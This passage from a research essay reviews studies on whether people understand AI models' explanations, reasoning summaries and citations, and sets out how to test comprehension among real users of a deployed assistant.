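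Unfaithful prose can also lead readers to the wrong answer, which is worse than leaving them guessing. In the experiment, the part of the curve beside the important stretch was random, so a shifted heatmap mostly left people guessing, and no group's average fell below 50%. The laptop explanation implies the wrong answer whenever the laptop with the better battery is listed second, so careful readers would score far below chance in those cases.

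Participants had 20 chances to find out that a heatmap was unreliable, whereas the shopper typically sees one recommendation and never learns what the assistant would have said about another pair of laptops. However, Baer and colleagues deliberately chose a task where outside knowledge was no help, while the shopper knows something about laptops and might wonder why the assistant ignored a large difference in price.

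Participants also saw a new heatmap for every curve they had to predict, whereas a test of prose has to use follow-up cases, so people must generalise from one explanation to another input. It is also hard to define an 85% correct sentence, since an assistant might name three factors and get one wrong, or name the right factors and leave out the order of the list.

An older experiment on a recommender system suggests that the kind of error in an explanation affects how well people understand the system. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Kulesza and colleagues varied whether explanations were correct and whether they included all the causes of a recommendation. People understood the system most accurately when explanations were both correct and complete, and completeness helped more than correctness. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least. A rough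 list that includes the order of the laptops might therefore teach the shopper more than a single accurate reason.

Baer and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that used written explanations. In one, people identified architectural styles with an AI's help, and in the other they worked on logic puzzles. Wrong explanations reduced accuracy in both. But these studies measured how well people did the task with the AI, not whether they could predict what the AI would do, so the explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI rather than what they understood about it.

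The best evidence about assistants would come from repeating the experiment with prose explanations. Researchers could build a simple recommender with a known rule, write explanations that name the right factor in 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of cases, and score every prediction against both answer keys.

### Whether prediction is all that matters

Some researchers would object that the behaviour key is fair. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) holds that people understand a model's rules if they can use them to predict its output correctly. Chen and colleagues also prefer to measure whether people can predict a model, because an explanation has to be useful to a person as well as faithful. On this view, the shopper who followed the misleading explanation doesn't understand the assistant, even if he understood the sentence, so his low score is correct.

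This position is reasonable for deciding whether to show the explanation. An explanation that leads people to wrong predictions isn't useful, however carefully they read it. The position also allows for explanations that help without being strictly faithful, a possibility Hong and Roth set out to test.

Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness evaluated separately and don't accept users' success at a task as evidence of it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* also criticises researchers for conflating faithfulness with usefulness, and recommends evaluating each separately.

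Separate scores are hard to obtain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use substitutes that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The q in the formula is one such substitute. It measures how often an ideal reader's predictions would be right, so q can be high even when the explanation names the wrong cause.

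The case for separate text and behaviour scores is still stronger when the claim is that users understand an assistant's stated reasons. A behaviour score of 59% could mean that people understood a poor explanation or that they were barely better than guessing, and a company would need to respond differently to each. The behaviour score can also go out of date even if the users and the wording stay the same. If an update makes the assistant stop favouring the first laptop, the explanation "because of its battery life" may become accurate. The old behaviour score would then no longer apply, but the text score would still show how many people had understood the explanation.

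## How fluent explanations raise confidence and agreement

A well-written explanation can change how people answer a test of understanding even if it teaches them nothing about the assistant. Fluent text reads easily, and people may take that ease as a sign that they have understood, so fluency can directly raise how highly they rate their own understanding. For example, Hase and Bansal's participants rated the composite explanations among the best, although these did not clearly improve their predictions.

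Fluency could affect the other tests too. A shopper who has read a smooth paragraph about battery life may be too confident to choose "cannot tell" on a content question. If asked which step in a reasoning trace mattered, he may pick the most convincing one.

In a prediction test, a fluent explanation can lead people to choose the answer they think is right instead of working out what the assistant would say. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that an assistant's explanation typically describes why an answer is correct, which isn't necessarily why the model gave it. A good argument for laptop A might convince a shopper that battery life is what matters. If a researcher then asks which of two other laptops the assistant would recommend, the shopper may predict the one he thinks is better.

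Explanations make users surer of their predictions. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations barely improved people's predictions, but average confidence rose by about two thirds of the largest amount possible.

### Agreeing, judging and understanding

Most experiments on fluent explanations measure whether people agree with an answer or can tell if it is right, not whether they understand why the assistant gave it.

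Suppose the shopper travels a lot, so laptop A really does suit him better, but the assistant recommended it only because it was first in the list. He could react in several ways:

| What the shopper does | Agrees with the assistant | Right about which laptop suits him | Right about why the assistant chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the explanation and buys A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swaps the order, sees the recommendation change, loses faith in the advice and buys B | No | No | Yes |
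| Swaps the order, then compares the specifications himself and buys A | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a user works at a desk and laptop B would suit him better, but the assistant recommends a different laptop. If he believes the assistant's explanation, he will be wrong about both the laptop and the assistant, but he will still count as agreeing. Researchers therefore need to know whether the answer was right before they can judge whether agreement is good or bad.

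### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Every question had two possible answers, and Theta was wrong half the time. Its responses included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan.

The researchers wanted the explanations for right and wrong answers to be equally fluent, so they gave ChatGPT an answer and asked it why that answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The table shows the results for responses without links.

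| | Right answer, no explanation | Right answer, explanation | Wrong answer, no explanation | Wrong answer, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants agreed with Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in their own final answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of Theta's justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

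Participants rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones. Explanations also made participants more confident in their final answers and much less likely to want to ask anything else, whether Theta was right or wrong.

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones even without an explanation.

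These results aren't good evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the table, explanations raised agreement by 11 points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones. But among responses that included links, they raised agreement more for wrong answers (8.7 points) than for right ones (6.5 points).

Explanations can still improve people's decisions by making them agree more often with an assistant that is usually right. If the changes in the table applied to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise users' accuracy by about 9 points (0.9 × 11.0 − 0.1 × 4.6), even if users had learned nothing about recognising its mistakes.

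### Confidence that doesn't separate right from wrong

To find out whether confidence is informative, researchers can check whether people are more confident about right answers than about wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} I(C_i > C_j)$$

Here $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ is a person's confidence in right answer $i$, and $C_j$ is their confidence in wrong answer $j$. $I$ is 1 if $C_i$ is higher than $C_j$ and 0 otherwise. AUC is therefore the share of right–wrong pairs in which the person was more confident in the right answer. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will score about 0.5, and someone who is always more confident in the right answer will score 1.

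Suppose someone gives three right answers confidence ratings of 60%, 70% and 80%, and two wrong answers ratings of 50% and 75%. The right answer has the higher rating in four of the six right-wrong pairs, so AUC is 0.67. If a more fluent explanation adds 15 points to every rating, AUC stays at 0.67, but average confidence rises from 67% to 82% even though only 60% of the answers are right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, where they asked 301 people to each estimate the probability that a language model's answers to 40 questions were right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

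In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. Their average AUC was only 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but people who read the explanations picked up little of it.

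In the second set, the researchers varied the length of the explanations for another 179 people. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest responses, about nine words long, gave the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, but no reason. People were more confident when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

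Explanations can leave people less confident than other kinds of help do. In the fact-checking study *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who saw explanations were less confident than people who saw retrieved evidence. But both groups were still too confident when they were wrong, with average confidence ratings above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The effect of saying "I am sure"

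Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. For all three models, people's confidence fell with each step down in stated certainty. This is reasonable if the wording matches how likely the model is to be right, but the researchers assigned the wording regardless of the model's internal confidence. "I am sure" could therefore appear with an answer to which the model had given a low probability, which may be partly why AUC was lower than in the first experiments.

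To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers analysed only the responses where it did. People's ratings of these responses distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than their ratings of the default explanations did. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, but their answers didn't become more accurate. Someone can correctly suspect that the model's answer is wrong and still not know which of the other three options is right.

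In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of certainty wording and reasoning errors. They showed 68 people six factual questions each, with a language model's answer and step-by-step reasons. Half the explanations contained a planted error but were similar in length and structure to the others. Some explanations ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", some with an expression of doubt, and the rest with neither.

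| | Accepted the answer | Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence expressing certainty | 96% | 5.96 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 5.59 |
| Sentence expressing doubt | 84% | 5.31 |
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 5.77 |
| Reasoning with a planted error | 86% | 5.47 |

Rewording the closing sentence to express certainty instead of doubt changed acceptance by 12 points, while an error in the reasoning changed it by only 8. The closing sentence contained no facts about the question, so people could not have used it to check the reasoning.

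Sun and colleagues also varied whether the reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when participants clicked a button. This made no significant difference, but only 22 or 23 people saw each version, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Participants' lower acceptance of flawed reasoning may not reflect good judgement, because the answer can still be correct. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed explanation placed Miami in California, then noted that it is actually on the Atlantic, and correctly answered no. A participant who spotted the error and rejected the answer would have been right about the reasoning but would have made a worse decision than someone who skimmed the text and clicked "accept".

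### Longer reasoning and more readable reasoning

Companies that offer assistants have to decide how much reasoning to show. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested three options in a preregistered experiment with 559 people. Participants solved ten problems like those in the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with help from an AI model that answered five correctly. One group saw only the model's answers. A second saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. A third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer.

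| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting and exciting the AI was to use (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| AUC of their confidence ratings | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |

Compared with answers alone, summaries made people like and trust the AI more, but didn't help them solve more problems or recognise their mistakes. This is the study's best-controlled comparison because GPT-5 produced the responses for both groups.

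People who saw full traces solved significantly fewer problems, but the length of the traces may not be the reason. The full traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 provides only summaries. Both models scored the same on the ten problems, but they may have written differently or made different kinds of mistakes. The button could also have affected the results.

Fernandes and colleagues emphasise that the full-trace group overestimated its performance the most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group. But the two groups' estimates were almost identical, so the difference arose because people shown full traces did worse without noticing, not because the traces made them think they had done better.

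The researchers suspect that people mistook a smooth, enjoyable exchange for a sign of their own competence. In their analysis, people who found the AI more interesting to use also overestimated themselves more. But participants rated the AI after estimating their scores, so they could have enjoyed it more because they thought they had done well.

One possible solution is to rewrite the reasoning for users. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model divide its solutions to grade-school maths problems into steps. Each step contained everything a reader needed to check it, and readers could click to see which earlier steps it relied on. This format made the model's output about three times as long, including markup hidden from users.

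Eighty people each checked four solutions, two of which were wrong. If they thought a solution was wrong, they told the model what to fix.

| | Reasoning written for users | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 43 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Correctly judged solutions as right or wrong | 62% | 68% |
| People who caught at least one wrong solution | 13 | 24 |
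| Wrong solutions fixed, among people who caught one | 36% | 60% |

People rated the new format as significantly easier to use and more useful, but they didn't judge the solutions more accurately with it. Accepting every solution would have scored 50%, so neither group did very well. Only 35% of the people with the new format caught a wrong solution, compared with 56% of the others. This gap falls just short of the usual threshold for significance on a simple test, so the new format may not have made people worse at judging solutions. The results show no sign that it made them better, but a company that relied on the ratings would have chosen it.

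### Controls that isolate fluency

None of these experiments tested whether people understood what had determined the AI's answers. To measure how much fluency affects such a test, a researcher could randomly assign people in a prediction test to see one of several kinds of explanation.

One control is an **empty explanation** of the same length as the real one. For the laptops, it might read: "I looked carefully at both laptops and weighed up the details you gave me, and A came out ahead." Like the placebic explanations in the Social Security study, it gives no reason. If people become just as confident after reading it, the increase doesn't depend on learning a reason. The shortest responses in the study by Steyvers and colleagues can't show this, because they omitted both the reasons and most of the text.

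Researchers can also compare the assistant's explanation with an **equally fluent explanation from a different model** that also recommended laptop A. This second explanation would contain sensible remarks about laptops but would not describe the assistant being tested. If it improved people's predictions just as much, the improvement must have come from general information or good writing rather than from anything specific to this assistant. Mayne and colleagues made this kind of swap with language models as readers, and most of the benefit remained. With human readers, the researcher should also match the two explanations for length and ease of reading.

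A **deliberately wrong explanation** shows whether people's responses depend on the content being true. Kim and colleagues used explanations that defended false answers, and Sun and colleagues planted errors in the reasoning. Both methods are useful for studying whether people can judge an answer. To study whether people understand the assistant's basis for an answer, researchers need an explanation that is wrong about the assistant, such as one that cites price when experiments have shown that price has no effect on its recommendations.

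Here are some made-up results for an assistant whose explanations are fairly faithful:

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3.2 |
| Empty, same length | 60% | 3.9 |
| From another model | 66% | 4.3 |
| Deliberately wrong | 48% | 4.3 |
| The assistant's own | 70% | 4.4 |

Without the controls, the researcher would know only that the assistant's explanations raised accuracy by 10 points and confidence by 1.2. The empty explanation shows that 0.7 of the 1.2-point rise in confidence would have happened without any reasons. The other model's explanation accounts for 6 of the 10 points of accuracy, so only 4 come from information about this assistant.

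The deliberately wrong explanation makes people's predictions worse, which shows that they use its content. But it makes them almost as confident as the assistant's own explanation does, so their confidence doesn't show whether they have learned something true.

These controls don't vary fluency itself. Testing it would require two versions with the same content and length, one smooth and one clumsy. Fernandes and colleagues recommend varying fluency at a fixed length in future work. If the smooth version raised confidence but not accuracy, fluency would be the most likely cause. If it raised both, the better writing probably helped people understand, and the whole effect of fluency shouldn't be treated as a bias.

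### When readable explanations help people find errors

An explanation gives readers something to check, and sometimes they catch a mistake. Three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Several participants noticed that Brazil's share is only about half.

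People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The texts were under 180 words, and readers needed no specialist knowledge to see the contradictions. When there was no explanation, links to sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers, from 78.2% to 68.2%.

Still, most people accepted an answer when its explanation contradicted it. Across responses with and without links, about 73% of people agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation, and agreement was only slightly lower when the explanation was contradictory. The contradictions also arose by chance, in only three questions, whose answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

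People may be better at finding errors if they work out their own answer first. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, about 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described comparing the AI's reasoning with their own. One participant described what they would do if they disagreed with the model and its reasoning wasn't persuasive: "I would stick with my answer". The researchers suggest that an assistant could ask for the user's thoughts while it generates its response.

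Hiding the AI's answer isn't enough to make people think before they see it. The researchers added the button to the full-trace version for this purpose, yet that group solved the fewest problems. About 35% of its members said they mainly relied on the AI for answers.

Many participants in the study by Sun and colleagues wanted reasoning in separate steps so they could see where it went wrong. Schröppel's format separated the steps, but people didn't catch more mistakes with it. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit. A shorter version might work better, especially for readers who know the subject well enough to recognise a bad step.

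Checking the text can only reveal errors in it. A shopper who confirms that laptop A's battery lasts longer may become even more confident that the recommendation was based on battery life.

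## Testing the ordinary users of a deployed assistant

Most of the people in the studies so far were paid to look at an explanation and answer questions about it. At home, the laptop shopper may read "I recommend laptop A" and buy it without reading the explanation. A test that measures only how well he would have understood the explanation would not detect this.

His conversation is also messier than a test question. He might describe his job in one message, mention his budget two messages later, and then ask for a recommendation. The assistant may rely on something from the first message that its explanation doesn't mention.

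An assistant may also give different answers to the same question. For a chatbot experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) needed a right and a wrong answer to each of six factual questions. They got both by putting each question to GPT-4.1 repeatedly.

Companies also replace their models. According to SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026* (2026), OpenAI planned to remove six models from ChatGPT on 13 February and make GPT-5.2 the default for everyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* now lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for free users, while Pro, Business and Enterprise customers can use GPT-6 Pro. Two people who say they use ChatGPT may therefore be using different models, and test results for one model may not apply to the other.

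### What assistants show of their reasoning

In the Claude app, users have to click a "Thinking" section above the answer to see a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic warns that its safety systems sometimes flag the content as risky, and the summary then stops partway with a message that the rest isn't available.

Apps built on Claude may show less, because Anthropic omits the thinking text by default on Claude 5 and later models, as it does on Claude Mythos Preview. But when Anthropic introduced extended thinking, it displayed the raw trace and said that this made Claude's answers easier to understand and check, a claim that a comprehension test could have evaluated.

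The forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* quotes OpenAI's API reference, which describes reasoning summaries as useful for debugging and understanding the model's reasoning. The thread is about a fault that made one type of summary come back empty on three models. In another thread, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user complains that OpenAI's coding assistant shows only the summary's headings, although developers can get a detailed version. Depending on the product, people using the same model might see several paragraphs, a few headings or nothing.

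In *Improving Clarity with 'Quote Important Thought'*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user objects that summarizing Gemini's thoughts changes the words and asks "who knows if it's summarized correctly".

None of these three companies appears to have published a test of whether users understand the summaries, though they may have run such tests privately.

### Citations and trust

Many people who never open a reasoning summary still see links to sources. Citations are probably the most common stated basis for an AI answer, largely because of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put Google's audience at 2.5 billion people a month. The overviews they collected averaged 8.5 sources, excluding the roughly one in eleven that had none.

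In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. They had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either relevant to the answer or taken at random from other participants' questions.

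People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it further.

ChatGPT didn't draw its answers from the relevant citations either. After it answered, a program searched Google for pages that matched the answer and attached the top results. Participants who assumed ChatGPT had used those pages were therefore wrong, even when the pages supported the answer.

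Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where "checking" meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't, but we can't tell whether checking reduced their trust or they checked because they were already suspicious.

### Who follows the links

In an Ipsos survey in the United Kingdom, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for Google searches with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat-like search. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports these results from a study by AOP, a trade body for online publishers, which lose visitors when people don't click. The figures measure stated intentions rather than actual clicks. They also cover only media links,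 so a link to a laptop maker's specifications wouldn't count.

About a third of users felt no need to click when they completely distrusted the source, and about the same share felt no need when they completely trusted it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews in which people looked for familiar outlets such as CNN among the citations and took them as a sign that the answer was credible, often without opening the link. Only 20 people were interviewed, but their habit would explain why citations can raise trust even if nobody reads them.

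Some people check answers, but not through the links the assistant provides. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. They could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. 82 people visited websites that weren't AI tools for every question, while 63 never did. Whether someone checked depended much more on the person than on the question.

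The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited. A researcher who recorded only clicks on citations would have missed almost all the checking. Participants probably checked more than people do at home, since they earned a small bonus for correct answers and had a search button in front of them. Even so, visiting more non-AI websites didn't make them more accurate.

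### Whether the cited pages support the answer

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected AI Overviews for trending Google searches over 40 days in spring 2026. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. Popular Science reported this as 11% of "results", which understates how many overviews were affected. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% had at least one unsupported claim.

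Most of the unsupported claims, 7.0% of all claims, didn't appear on any cited page. Another 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page said it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

The true rate may be lower than 11% because the researchers couldn't read cited pages on social media. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would be about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed before the researchers saved them, so correct forecasts looked unsupported.

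Agnoli and colleagues got much worse results when they put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

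By contrast, Xu and colleagues found support for almost 95% of health claims, probably in part because they accepted support from any page cited in the overview. Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement only against the pages cited for it, which is closer to what happens when a user clicks the link beside a sentence. The two studies also used different software to judge support, and the health questions were long and conversational, while the other study used trending searches.

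Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews with criteria that doctors had written for each question. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, so good citations don't reliably indicate good medical advice.

### What to ask about a citation

Suppose the assistant recommends laptop A, writes that its battery lasts 14 hours, and links to a review. A researcher could ask the shopper four questions about the link:

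| Question | Correct answer | How the researcher finds it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the link there to support? | That the battery lasts 14 hours | By reading the assistant's answer |
| Here is the relevant passage from the review. Does it support that statement? | Yes or no | By having careful readers compare the two |
| If the review had given 9 hours, would the assistant still have recommended A? | Whatever the assistant does | By changing the review and running the assistant again |
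| Does the link show that the assistant chose A because of the review? | No | By definition, since a link can't show this |

The second question is the most useful for someone deciding whether to act on the answer. If the review says 14 hours, it matters less where the assistant first found the number. But a shopper who answers correctly still needs to understand that the review supports a fact about the battery, not the recommendation.

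For the third question, the researcher has to control what the assistant reads. She gives it a copy of the review with the battery life changed from 14 hours to 9. She also has to change the figure anywhere else it appears, including in the specifications the shopper pasted in, or the assistant could take the original number from there. She leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged.

"Do you trust this source?" wouldn't test comprehension. Someone could trust the reviewer completely without knowing which statement the link supports.

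### Choosing conversations and establishing the assistant's behaviour

A test of ordinary users should start with their real conversations with the assistant. The researcher should first sample users and then take one recent conversation from each, because if she sampled conversations directly, people who use the assistant all day would dominate the results. In the UK survey, almost half of people aged 18 to 34 used ChatGPT more than once a week, compared with 11% of those aged 55 or over.

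The researcher should record the model and subscription plan for each conversation and keep only the conversations in which the assistant gave a reason or source for an answer. This would usually exclude a request for a birthday poem, for example. She should also report how many conversations remain, since the results apply only to those.

Next, she writes follow-up cases by changing one detail of each conversation. When an answer is several paragraphs long, she can ask about one part of it, such as whether the assistant will tell the user to see a doctor that day.

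If she changes the shopper's first message in a long conversation, the assistant's later replies might change too. Keeping the original replies isolates the effect of the edit, but can produce a conversation that makes no sense. For the main test, I would regenerate the replies because that is more realistic. She would have to do this in every repeated run, since the new replies will also vary.

She then runs each original conversation and follow-up case many times with the same model version and settings. If the assistant recommends A in 16 of 20 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If it does so in 40 of 50 runs, the range narrows to 67% to 89%.

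The researcher could treat an answer as the assistant's behaviour if it appears in at least 80% of runs. Cases where no answer reaches 80% have no single correct prediction, so the researcher should leave them out of the main score and report how many there were. If a quarter of the cases are this unstable, users need to know that as much as the assistant's reasons.

She also needs saved copies of any web pages the assistant used, because the facts can change. One question in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues was which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the study, but soon afterwards their source listed Guyana.

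### Showing the explanations and asking the questions

The researcher now recruits other users of the same assistant and randomly assigns each person to one of three groups. One group sees answers without explanations, another sees the real explanations, and the third sees control explanations, such as equally fluent ones from a different model. Each person stays in the same group throughout, because someone who has read one explanation may apply it to later cases.

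The test screen should look like the real product. If users normally have to click to see the reasoning, they should have to click in the test too. Otherwise, the test would measure how well people understand an explanation that many would never have seen.

Each person sees ten conversations and makes one prediction about each. The content question comes after the prediction, because asking what the explanation said any earlier would send people back to read it. People who saw no explanation can instead say what reason they would expect the assistant to give. Their answers show how often people who saw the explanation could have answered the content question correctly by guessing.

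The researcher scores every prediction against both the text answer key and the behaviour answer key. The text-key score of the group without explanations shows how often people match the explanation by chance or common sense.

### People who don't read the explanation

The test should record whether each person opened the explanation and how long it stayed on the screen. For citations, it should also record whether they opened the link or looked elsewhere.

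Laboratory studies often exclude people who don't seem to be paying attention. Yazan and colleagues started with 231 participants and kept 199. They removed people who failed most of the attention checks, people who rushed through and always chose the chatbot's answer, and people who gave nearly identical ratings without using the chatbot or any other source. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment that needs people to engage with the task, but some real users also accept every answer without checking it, and a company needs to know how many.

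A study should include users who don't read the explanation in its main result and also report their results separately. Suppose 20% of users open the explanation, and reading it raises their prediction accuracy from 60% to 70%. If everyone else stays at 60%, the average across all users rises to only 62%. The 2-point gain is the explanation's average effect on all users, and the 10-point gain is its effect on those who read it.

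The researcher can measure the gain among readers by dividing the overall gain by the share who opened the explanation, which gives 2 / 0.20 = 10 points. This works if the explanation has no effect on the predictions of people who never open it. She can't get the figure by comparing readers with everyone in the group without explanations, because people who choose to read may differ from the rest in other ways. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, for instance, people who trusted chatbots less were more likely to visit other websites.

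### How many users the test needs

The number of users depends mostly on how small a gain the researcher wants to detect. For two groups with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent responses needed in each is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling 60% from 65% requires an n of about 1,470.

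Ten responses from one person contain less information than ten responses from different people, because some people are consistently better at the task. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much of the variation in responses comes from such differences between people. With m responses per person, the researcher has to multiply n by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If ρ is 0.05 and each person gives ten responses, this factor is 1.45. The test then needs about 2,130 responses per group, or 213 users.

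| Accuracy without and with the explanation | Independent responses per group | Users per group if ρ = 0.05 | Users per group if ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 51 | 99 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 213 | 412 |
| 60% and 62% | 9,330 | 1,353 | 2,612 |

Three groups of 213 make about 640 users. If the researcher compares the real explanations with both other groups, she should use a stricter significance threshold for each comparison, which raises the number to about 258 per group. A company could easily recruit that many people. But if only a fifth of users open the explanation, a 10-point benefit to those who read it averages out to the 2-point gain in the last row, and the test needs more than 1,300 users per group.

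The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and the right value may depend on the answer key. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people differed considerably in their accuracy on questions the chatbot got right, and also on questions it got wrong. People who trusted the chatbot did better on the first kind and worse on the second, so these differences largely cancelled out and overall accuracy hardly varied between people.

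The same could happen on the behaviour answer key, where someone who always follows the explanation will be right when it is faithful and wrong when it isn't. On the text answer key, a careful reader has an advantage in every case, so ρ is probably higher. I would plan for ρ = 0.20 on that key and estimate the real value in a pilot study.

Ignoring this correlation can make a result look more certain than it is. When Ding and colleagues compared zero, one and five citations, their main test treated about 3,000 trust ratings as independent, although each person had given ten. Their result would still be clear if ρ were 0.05, but it would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance if ρ were 0.30, which is plausible for one person's repeated trust ratings.

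Conversations vary too. In the results from Yazan and colleagues, overall accuracy varied far more between questions than between people. If all 640 users saw the same ten conversations, the researcher would learn a lot about those ten but little about the assistant in general. With 200 conversations, each would still get about 11 responses per group.

### Selection, consent and the effect of being tested

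People who agree to take part may not be typical users. Most people who began the study by Yazan and colleagues dropped out after the introduction, which the researchers attributed to having to install a browser extension. Accepting an invitation inside the assistant would take less effort, but the invitation would still attract people with time and an interest in AI. The researcher should report how many people declined and compare the participants with all users by age, plan and frequency of use. She can then give more weight to underrepresented groups, although weighting won't help if the people who declined also read differently from others of the same age and plan.

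Researchers need separate permission from users to study their conversations. A question about a rash or a debt can be very private, and a conversation may mention someone, such as the user's brother, who never agreed to appear in a study. Removing names may not be enough if the story is recognisable. The researcher could change details such as the town or the job, then run the assistant again to check that the changes don't affect its answer.

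Some control explanations are false, which raises another ethical problem. Nobody should receive a false explanation for a medicine they are about to take, even if the researcher corrects it later. This is a good reason to show participants other people's conversations, although they may read about a stranger's laptop less carefully than about their own. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that some explanations may be inaccurate, and tell them afterwards which ones were. The warning will probably make participants more suspicious than usual, but everyone who sees an explanation receives the same warning.

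The test can also change how people read. After the first content question, the shopper knows that more are coming and may open every explanation after that. His first response is therefore the closest to his normal behaviour. The researcher can analyse first responses separately, but with 213 users per group, she would reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Tiredness may have the opposite effect later on. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants became less likely to message the chatbot as the session went on.

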